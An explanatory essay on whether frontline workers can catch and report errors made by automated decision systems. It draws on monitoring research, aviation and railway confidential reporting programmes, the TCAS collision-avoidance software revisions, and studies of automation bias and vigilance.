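# Frontline workers as a check on errors by automated decision systems

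## Automated instructions, the people who carry them out, and what monitoring can see

An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, whose output decides a case or tells a person what to do. Courts use such systems to score defendants before trial, hospitals to flag patients who may have sepsis, and delivery firms to plan routes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers the predictive kind, which applies statistical patterns from past records to individuals. A rule-based shift scheduler is also an automated decision system, since its mistakes affect the people who follow it in much the same way.

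Much of the output of automated decision systems has no effect until somebody acts on it. A frontline worker is someone who carries out, applies or passes on this output and sees its results first-hand, such as the nurse who gets the sepsis alert, the caseworker who explains a refusal, or the driver at the kerb. These workers encounter the system's errors directly, while the engineers and managers who could fix them usually do not.

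Researchers use the term algorithmic management for the use of software to assign, schedule, rate, pay or discipline workers. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers found that 90 per cent of firms in the United States had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 per cent in Japan. The survey counted tools as simple as a record of working time, so the figures measure the use of supervisory software in general, not of AI specifically. Among managers whose firms used the tools, the most common concern was unclear accountability when a decision turned out wrong, which 28 per cent raised.

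### A delivery route that does not work

*Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* (Enriquez 2023), a sociologist's account that draws on interviews with workers under automated managers, describes a typical case. A driver for Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver parcels in their own cars, has a drop-off outside the route on the app's map. An Uber driver faces a similar problem when the route runs down a street with a dangerous surface. The app tracks how closely each driver keeps to the route, and other drivers warn that leaving it too often can get a driver fired. Often with no human manager to ask, the driver can either leave the route, finish the job and wait for a warning email, or stay on it and burn fuel circling the house.

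The bad route is a system error, meaning an output that is wrong given the system's own purpose, whether because of bad data, a software fault, a poor model or a case the system was not designed to handle. A route that a driver merely finds dull is not a system error under this definition, and neither is a refusal that correctly applies a harsh rule.

Suppose the driver leaves the route and delivers the parcel. If the rules allow this, it is an override, a permitted decision to depart from the system's output. If they do not, it is a workaround, an informal and usually unrecorded way of getting the job done despite the system. A driver who recognises the dangerous street in time and turns off has also had a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not, often because someone caught it. In each case the parcel or passenger arrives, but the map is not corrected, so the next driver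 gets the same route.

To get the map changed, a driver has to send a report, meaning a message about a suspected system error to someone who could correct the system and not only the individual case. Phoning the customer to ask for the right entrance is not a report in this sense. According to Amazon Flex's *It's now easier to navigate deliveries* (2022), drivers can report map faults in the app by tapping a flag on the map and marking the change they want, and the company reviews the feedback and replies. This feature could be part of a reporting programme, which is a standing arrangement for receiving, protecting, analysing and answering reports.

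Amazon both supplies this app and runs the deliveries. Elsewhere, the organisation that uses a system (the deployer) has often bought it from the organisation that builds or supplies it (the provider). Liu and colleagues point out that many public bodies must buy or borrow models because they lack the data or staff to train their own, and that a vendor's performance figures may be of little use in predicting how well a model will work in a different place. A hospital or welfare office in that position can learn of a fault but be unable to fix it.

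### How organisations check a running system

Monitoring covers the technical and managerial checks on a running system, such as logs, error alerts, performance statistics and sample audits. For ordinary software, engineers mostly track whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how often it crashes, but these checks are not enough for a system that learns from data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid answers while their quality falls. For example, a navigation app can run without errors or delays while directing people to the wrong gate.

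Engineers therefore add software that checks each incoming record against a schema, a set of rules about which fields must be present, what type they have and what range they may take. A record with a missing postcode or a negative parcel weight fails. But a record that follows all the rules passes even if it is wrong. The map pin for an address may sit at a locked back gate and still have valid coordinates, and a claimant's income may be entered under the wrong month and still be a plausible amount. Finding these mistakes requires comparing the record with the actual situation, as a driver does simply by arriving at the locked gate.

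Drift statistics compare today's data with a baseline, usually the data on which the developers trained the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of the field, separates three kinds of drift. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. Prediction drift is a change in P(Ŷ), the mix of the model's predictions. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the true outcome to expect from a given input. Feature drift and prediction drift are easy to monitor because engineers can compute them without knowing any true outcomes. But if a city closes a bridge, the addresses and predicted journey times can stay the same as last week while the real journeys take twice as long. This is concept drift, which the other two statistics would miss, and Naveed and colleagues found only two sources out of 94 that monitored it. A Christmas rush, by contrast, shifts the inputs but may do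 no harm. An error that was already in the baseline produces no drift, since nothing has changed.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested 22 input features at every step of a simulation, and some crossed the alarm threshold by chance before any real drift had begun. Later alerts did not correspond to the size of the drift. Meanwhile, precision, the share of flagged cases that were truly positive, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

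Outcome measures avoid the guesswork by comparing predictions with what happened, but they work only if the outcomes are known in time. The same simulation tested an alarm set to fire when precision dropped by more than 5 per cent. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm fired soon after the decline began. With a week's delay, it lagged by several steps. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired within the simulated period. Any outcome-based alarm has to wait for outcomes, though the exact lags depend on the simulation's set-up, which assumed 300 cases a day.

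Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the medical version, long known as verification bias. Only patients whom clinicians select for a definitive test get a definitive answer, so accuracy figures computed on those patients can mislead about everyone else. If the software scores a patient as low risk and a doctor sends them home untested, the statistics don't count a miss even if the patient is ill. Similarly, if a judge denies bail because of a high score, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. Nobody rechecks these cases, and the records don't show which decisions were wrong.

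Frontline workers also remove some outcomes from the record when they correct errors. Naveed and colleagues list this kind of erasure by corrective action as one reason why true outcomes are missing. When the driver finds the right entrance unaided, the log records a parcel delivered on time, and an analyst will count the route as a success. The system therefore looks better when workers are good at repairing its bad outputs.

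An analyst cannot reliably identify the lost errors just by looking for places where drivers left the recommended path, because drivers also have their own ways of working. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) examined delivery routes from a public Amazon dataset, using 6,112 of them to train its model, and found that they differed systematically from the shortest-time tours. Drivers tended to group stops by zone and work through the zones in an orderly way. The study compared their routes with a theoretical shortest tour, not with the instructions they had received, so the result does not measure disobedience. It does show that departures from the computed optimum are too common to serve as an error signal without the driver's reason.

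Even prompt and complete outcome data can measure the wrong thing. A firm that wants safe, reliable delivery may count parcels per hour, which leaves out damage to a driver's own car. Practitioners at three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology named two such hazards, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). One is Goodhart's law, by which a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Liu and colleagues similarly complain that developers test predictive systems in public services for accuracy, but nobody is accountable for whether they help. One of their examples is Wisconsin's early-warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out, which an observational study suggested had weak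 or no effects on student success.

Complaint counts draw on people outside the technical team, but a low count is poor evidence of few errors, because people complain only if they know about a decision, suspect a mistake and think the effort worthwhile. American health insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, which are not necessarily automated, suggest how much can stay hidden. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis of private plans within the public programme for older people, found that only 11.5 per cent of denials were appealed, but insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7 per cent of those. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives a reversal rate of 67 per cent for 2025. Neither rate should be applied to the denials that nobody contested,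 because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Sample audits, in which reviewers re-examine a selection of cases, come closest to what a frontline worker does, since a person looks at the case itself. But a small random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects every address on a new housing estate that receives one in a thousand deliveries, a random audit of 200 deliveries has about an 82 per cent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of including none to that estate, but the driver who serves it meets the fault every day. Auditors also tend to work from the stored record, so they can miss a mistake in it that is well formed. Checking every case is difficult too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI grader's marks on two exercises with 41 student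 answers each. Many went through the tests one by one and said they found this ineffective and frustrating.

There is surprisingly little evidence on how much all these checks catch together. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. No source covered the whole system from incoming data to effects on the organisation, and human feedback was a comparatively rare input. These gaps make it plausible that frontline workers notice things that don't appear on the dashboards, but whether they do is an empirical question.

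### From an oddity to a correction

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person stops or changes a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone retrains or redesigns the system or changes how people use it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written finding for one patient provides real-time oversight, and can also report the pattern of errors to the people who provide systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight is deliberate and must be explicitly assigned. By that standard the driver at the gate is not an overseer, whatever the driver knows. An observation like the driver's must pass through five steps to become oversight.

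1. Noticing: the worker sees that something is odd. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, can stop the process at once.
2. Attribution: the worker concludes that the system is at fault, and not a customer's typing error, a temporary road closure or a wrong turn. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an automated output, even a good one, after seeing it err, can lead a worker to blame the system wrongly.
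3. Reporting: the worker tells someone who could correct the system. This takes time, a known channel and some confidence that the message will not rebound on its sender.
4. Receipt: a competent person gets the message, understands it and can separate a recurring fault from a one-off. Where deployer and provider are different organisations, the message may have to cross from one to the other. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was often unclear what the plan was once someone had found an anomaly.
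5. Correction: someone changes the data, the model, the rule or the conditions of use. In the radiology example of Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected kinds of case and reports the problem to the vendor.

An override needs only the first step or two, but a correction needs all five, and the losses compound. To use invented figures, if an observation had a 70 per cent chance of surviving each step it reached, about 17 per cent of observations would end in a correction (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Making the reporting step perfect would raise that only to 24 per cent. This calculation leaves out that many drivers may meet the same locked gate, and one good report may be enough. Because observations can be lost at any step, people who agree that workers' knowledge goes to waste can disagree about the remedy.

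Advocates of a protected reporting programme think the main failure is in reporting. They hold that workers already know of many system errors and would report them if they had a safe channel and competent people to receive the reports. Those who consider workers poor detectors of system errors think the main failure comes earlier, in noticing and attribution, because people accept wrong outputs, reject right ones and often cannot tell which is which. Those who stress workers' lack of power also point to reporting, but they blame workers' dependence on the organisation that would receive the report, which a new channel does not change.

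## The case for a protected reporting programme

Advocates of a protected reporting programme usually model it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Aviation workers in the United States have used the system since 1976 to report hazards, including their own mistakes. The space agency NASA runs it, and the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds it.

### Why NASA receives the reports

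On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

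The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but it also fined pilots and suspended their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew aviation and could not punish anyone, to receive and analyse the reports. Other industries have run into the same conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine of them and found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability. People who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer the information a regulator needs in order to learn.

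### What a reporter gets in return

Anyone may report an actual or potential safety problem, whether or not they have broken a rule. Under the current rules, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for anyone who can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

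The ten days run from the violation, or from when the person learned of it or should have. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other FAA violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the person to be unqualified. If someone reports a crime or an accident to ASRS, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Air traffic controllers can report to ASRS, but a separate programme governs their protection from penalties.

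The waiver gives people a selfish reason to report, and their reports often describe more than their own mistakes. In one report in NASA ASRS's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a private pilot flying up the Californian coast called the controllers at least four times without an answer, descended to pass beneath their airspace, and then strayed into it for about a minute. The pilot admitted to losing track of position, but also wrote that radio reception on that stretch had been poor for years, which a radar record of the incursion would not have shown, and suggested where to put a new transceiver.

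### From a form to an alert

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for urgent hazards, sort the report into broad categories and decide whether it needs fuller analysis. If a pilot and a controller both report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. The analysts are pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics with at least ten years' experience (NASA ASRS, 2021). To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA ASRS does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

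Every form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details, so an analyst can telephone the reporter to clear up a point. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no copy, and the reporter can use it to prove that the report was on time. Analysts also delete any other details that could identify someone, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. A fully anonymous form would rule out follow-up questions, and a permanent file of names would expose people if it leaked. The FAA states that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management.

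When a report describes a fixable hazard, ASRS sends an alert without names to the responsible organisation. It sends Alert Bulletins for urgent matters and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, and staff discuss some of both in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. One notice in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting, near the Gipper navigation beacon. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the loop, and replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. Like the map pin at the locked gate, each chart was presumably well formed, so checking either one alone could have missed the problem.

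ASRS cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In another report in the August 2026 newsletter, a controller described a jet on a collision course with a small aircraft near Teterboro, New Jersey, and asked for a change to the airspace there, writing, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." ASRS also publishes selected reports in an online database that researchers, airlines and the public can search. Analysts code these reports in a standard way but do not investigate them, and NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the contents.

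### How many people report

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 11,992 in June 2026. Its running total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. Of the June reports, 5,792 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 2,022 from flight attendants, 1,896 from general aviation pilots, 432 from controllers, 343 from dispatchers and 289 from mechanics. The rest came from military and other reporters. ASRS issued 35 alerts that month, about one for every 340 reports. These figures are good evidence that people will report under such a scheme. They do not measure how often things go wrong because, as NASA ASRS cautions, some groups know the programme better than others or are more willing to use it.

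Most of these reports reach NASA through an airline. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the programme's paperwork, gives 126,000 ASRS reports as the upper end of yearly intake, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85 per cent) from their own reporting systems. Many of those systems belong to the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the airline, the FAA and usually a union review employees' reports together. To encourage such programmes, the FAA forgoes enforcement against organisations that find, disclose and promptly correct their own violations, under its *AC 120-66C* (2020). Only about 19,000 reports a year would therefore fit the popular picture of a worker who bypasses the employer and writes to NASA. This partly supports the advocates' case, because it suggests that workers will also use an employer's channel if the regulator and the union are involved. But it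 also means that NASA's independence explains the high numbers less fully.

### Confidential reporting on the railways

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for the US railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, and handles reports in much the same way. According to NASA C3RS's *Report Processing*, experienced railway staff read each report, look for hazards, classify the contributing factors and return the identification strip. A team from labour, management and the regulator at each participating railway then considers what to change.

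The main difference between C3RS and ASRS is that C3RS also protects reporters from discipline by their employer, which many workers fear more than a regulator's penalties. The ASRS waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties. C3RS has narrower coverage, however, because its protection applies only where a railway has signed an agreement with the regulator.

NASA expects about 4,000 C3RS reports a year, all of them directly from workers. Each of the two programmes costs the government about $3 million a year to run, or roughly $24 per report for ASRS and $750 for C3RS. The comparison is a little unfair to C3RS, since most ASRS reports arrive through airlines that have already done some of the work, and many get no more than a first screening. Still, a small programme with expert readers seems to be expensive per report. A volume of 4,000 reports shows that railway workers use the channel,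 but finding out whether the railways are safer as a result would require comparing accident rates at participating and non-participating railways before and after the participants joined.

Britain's confidential service for railway workers, CIRAS, began in Scotland in 1996, and the government extended it to the whole main-line network after the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999. CIRAS staff take down a worker's concern, remove identifying details, put it to the company responsible and pass the company's answer back to the worker. CIRAS protects workers by keeping their names from the company, and does not offer a waiver of penalties. It therefore suits concerns about rosters, equipment or working practices better than admissions of a personal mistake. Of the three programmes, it comes closest to guaranteeing a reply, which advocates consider essential if people are to report again.

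### Honest error and recklessness

No reporting programme can excuse everything. If pilots could escape punishment for flying drunk by filling in a form, neither the public nor other pilots would accept the programme. The usual solution, called "just culture", is to punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest errors. European Union aviation law protects decisions that are in keeping with a person's experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Managers often ask whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will do little to prevent a repeat.

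The FAA waives penalties only for "inadvertent" conduct, a term that is narrower than it sounds. According to Rotor & Wing International, the leading case for many years was *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), in which the court held that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. In the court's example, someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a coffee cup has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup down at the very edge of a table has not, even if they never meant it to spill. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a later case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties, upheld a finding that a licence-holder's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Such a person does not qualify for the waiver even if they report on time.

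If a programme for automated decision systems copied the FAA's wording, which excludes deliberate acts, it would withhold protection from many of the people with most to report. Almost every workaround is deliberate, and workarounds are among the best clues to a bad output. A driver who turns off a dangerous street against the app's instructions acts deliberately, as does a nurse who enters a false value to get past a faulty screen. The programme would need a further rule that protects reasonable departures from the system's output, perhaps on condition that the worker reports them promptly.

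### Crews, controllers and collision-avoidance software

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is an automated system that changed after its users complained. Its rule-based software tells pilots what to do. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a* (Drumm, 1996) explains that the equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time to closest approach. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction about climbing or descending. The FAA required TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats from the end of 1993, but most of the US fleet had it earlier.

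Early versions of TCAS issued many unnecessary advisories. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II) and Nuisance Resolution Advisories* (1994) describes a typical case. Controllers clear a departing aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet and an arriving one to descend to 11,000, so they will level off 1,000 feet apart. Because TCAS has no access to these clearances, it projects both aircraft onwards at their current rates, predicts a conflict, and instructs the climbing aircraft to keep climbing and the descending one to keep descending. If both pilots comply, each aircraft flies through its assigned altitude and into airspace that a different controller is managing.

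Complaints about such advisories came in through several channels. The most important was a joint programme of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' groups, which the Flight Safety Foundation (1992) describes. In questionnaires, 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers reported 359 unnecessary advisories to pilots who were following normal procedures, 86 altitude deviations of more than 1,000 feet, and 30 cases in which pilots needlessly broke off an approach. The workers had identified a genuine problem but often overstated its size. When government auditors examined 23 reported deviations of more than 1,000 feet, they found that only five had been that large.

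ASRS had also received almost 2,000 reports about TCAS by the end of 1992, and its staff analysed a random sample of 170 for the FAA and the NTSB. *TCAS 2, Genie Out Of The Bottle?* (Mellone, 1993) gives their overall assessment that TCAS had made flying safer but still had technical problems and was sometimes hard to work with. Pilots had written 159 of the 170 reports, and most of the TCAS reports reaching ASRS were favourable. Controllers saw the same advisories as a source of sudden, unexplained movements in crowded airspace, and their union wanted to halt further installations. Someone who relied on ASRS alone would therefore have heard mostly from pilots, the group that liked the system.

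The developers released a revised version, 6.04, in late 1992. According to Drumm, it greatly reduced nuisance advisories at Dallas–Fort Worth, one of the airports that had prompted complaints. Soon afterwards, an incident near Seattle revealed a more serious problem. Two aircraft were about to level off 1,000 feet apart when TCAS instructed them to cross. One pilot followed the controller's instructions and levelled off, while the other followed TCAS and flew through the first aircraft's altitude. Specialists at first assumed that the crossing would have been safe if both pilots had followed TCAS. But when they simulated many variations of the encounter, they found some in which both pilots followed TCAS and the aircraft still passed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This was partly due to a flaw in the logic that could display the wrong rate of climb or descent.

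The FAA ordered airlines to install a corrected version, 6.04a, by 30 December 1994, and in the meantime advised pilots to slow their climb or descent as they neared their assigned altitude. Drumm's team tested the new version in about two million simulated encounters. It resolved all the Seattle-type cases and did not appear to add new problems. The FAA then went back to the pilots to ask how the software was performing (Aviation Week, *FAA Surveys Pilots on TCAS Software Update*).

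This is a fairly good case for organised reporting, but a weaker one for ASRS in particular. Complaints from controllers and airlines led to version 6.04, and a real incident led engineers to the encounter they needed to simulate. But the joint programme contributed more than ASRS did, and tests before the rollout had already shown a high number of unnecessary alerts. No pilot or controller could have found the flaw in the logic from a single flight, and engineers needed a simulator, the source code and a reason to look for it.

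### From aviation to AI

The lesson from the TWA crash carries over most directly. Many hospitals may buy the same sepsis alert, and many welfare offices the same eligibility software. If a nurse at one hospital discovers that the alert fails for patients on a certain drug, the hospital may warn its own staff, just as the other airline warned its own pilots, but the other hospitals won't hear about it. An independent body could collect such reports, notice when several deployers had the same problem, and alert the provider and everyone else who uses the product. It could also combine a nurse's report with one from a laboratory technician who saw a different part of the same fault.

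Several proposals for AI draw on this record. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, wants the law to require organisations to report certain incidents to an independent body, which would also take voluntary reports and reports from the public. It favours this mixture partly because voluntary reporting in health care has missed incidents. Wei and Heim see a case for several channels aimed at different groups, noting that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation employee. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that adverse events involving the most capable AI models be reported. These proposals cover AI incidents in general, and frontline workers are only one of the groups who might report them.

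The main objection is that pilots are unusual workers. They hold licences, so the FAA can offer them something valuable by promising not to suspend them. A warehouse picker has no licence and mainly fears dismissal, which a waiver of regulatory penalties would not prevent. Pilots are also expensive to train and hard to replace, which gives an airline reason to hesitate before punishing one for speaking up. They also share the danger, since they may die if they ignore a fault in collision-avoidance software. When a caseworker passes on a wrong refusal, only the claimant goes without money.

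Advocates can reply that ASRS already goes well beyond pilots. Flight attendants are easier for an airline to replace than pilots, yet in June 2026 they sent more reports than general aviation pilots did. Controllers, dispatchers and mechanics together sent over a thousand that month, although they are not normally on board. Protection can also be adapted to what each group fears. C3RS adds protection against the employer's discipline, and a similar agreement could cover dismissal from a warehouse or removal from a delivery app. As for shared danger, many frontline workers do suffer from a system's errors, though less severely. The driver at the locked gate loses time and fuel, and the caseworker faces the angry claimant.

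This reply addresses the motive to report better than the risk. Most people in the ASRS figures work in a heavily regulated industry with strong unions, and C3RS protects workers only where the employer has agreed to it. Removing names may also protect workers less in other industries. A report about an unnecessary TCAS advisory could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a warehouse's logs record who scanned which parcel and when, so a manager could often work out who had filed a report. A programme for such workers would have to remove times and places as well as names, and engineers would lose some of the detail they need to find the fault.

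The programme would also need someone with the power to act on the reports. Only a few airlines had adopted version 6.04, which was optional. Airlines installed version 6.04a by the end of 1994 because the FAA ordered them to.

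## The case that workers are poor detectors of system errors

Workers can report only what they notice, and they may be wrong about it, as when they overstated altitude deviations in the dispute over TCAS. Critics of frontline oversight consider such mistakes typical.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents, mostly laws, bills and official guidance, that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data-protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials can still use their discretion to override an output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the official is allowed to disagree with the system, understands how it works and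 considers other information too.

Green argues that none of these approaches works. An official who approves everything can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research Green cites suggests they do not. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which pushed up detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

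These findings stem from a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules lend legitimacy to flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that may not change any is useless. By appealing to judges' discretion, the court was able to approve a tool whose accuracy it doubted. Similarly, the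 Austrian employment service praises its algorithm for objectivity, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics object. Agency heads and vendors can thus take credit when a system succeeds and blame the official who used it when it fails.

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require agencies to prove that human oversight works, rather than letting algorithms run alone. It has two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is trustworthy for the task, and that the decision does not need more individual judgement than an algorithm allows. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency may rely mainly on it. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people decide by default, and the algorithm may assist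 only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. Developers would run these experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep tracking overrides after deployment. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it.

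The evidence for the first charge is stronger for some jobs than for others. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which officials cannot check when they make the decision. A driver at a locked gate, by contrast, can see that the way is blocked. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation also has not clearly made an error, since judges must consider more than the score. Green also cites contrary evidence from an evaluation in Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

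### Why people miss rare errors

Watching for long periods is difficult in itself. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research, Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people watching for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

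People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, whose participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. Psychologists explain such results with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from a non-target) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before saying that a target is there).

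Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say "present" (a standardised difference of 1.80), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change (0.13). Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that nothing was there. Few workplaces give feedback so quickly, so laboratory studies that do may overstate the problem.

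A raised criterion suggests that people still perceive the difference and could be persuaded to mention it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a less hopeful explanation. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. People who miss a target this way have no suspicion to report. The task was unusually dull, with 1,420 near-identical displays, so the result probably applies better to a caseworker approving a queue of files than to a driver.

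Checking also takes time, so people limit how much they do. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described adjusting their checks to the time available, the apparent stakes and their confidence in the AI. This can be reasonable. If a caseworker receives 200 outputs a day, 1 per cent of them are wrong and each takes three minutes to check, finding the two errors would take ten hours. Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops preferred to look where they expected the AI to go wrong, which is quicker but misses errors elsewhere.

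Accuracy figures do not show how much checking a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 per cent and the other 29.6 per cent. It also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

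Workers can also lose a skill when a system does the work that used to maintain it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. Before the change, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make oversight weakest where people have relied on a good system for longest.

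### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Automation bias takes two forms. A nurse may fail to act because no alert sounded, or may follow an alert that the patient's condition contradicts. With algorithm aversion, by contrast, a nurse may ignore an alert because an earlier one was false. The two tendencies do not cancel out, since the first lets errors through and the second leads workers to reject correct advice.

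*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians reviewed a series of 21 fictional patients, each with an AI recommendation, and were told after each decision whether the recommendation had been right. The participants accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16 per cent of the right ones. The second figure may be a little high, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. The AI was designed to be wrong about half the time, far more often than any hospital would tolerate, and the nurses were judging diagnoses on paper that they might not make at work.

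Interventions that look sensible can do harm when the system is more accurate than the person. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a recurring pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, in which people do better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. It suggests that this happens because people underestimate the system and want to feel useful, especially when they are responsible for the final decision. Green, however, cites studies in which results improved when people were asked for a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's suggestion. A radiologist can work this way, but it is hardly possible for a courier who first sees a job when the app shows the route.

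### What a worker's flag is worth

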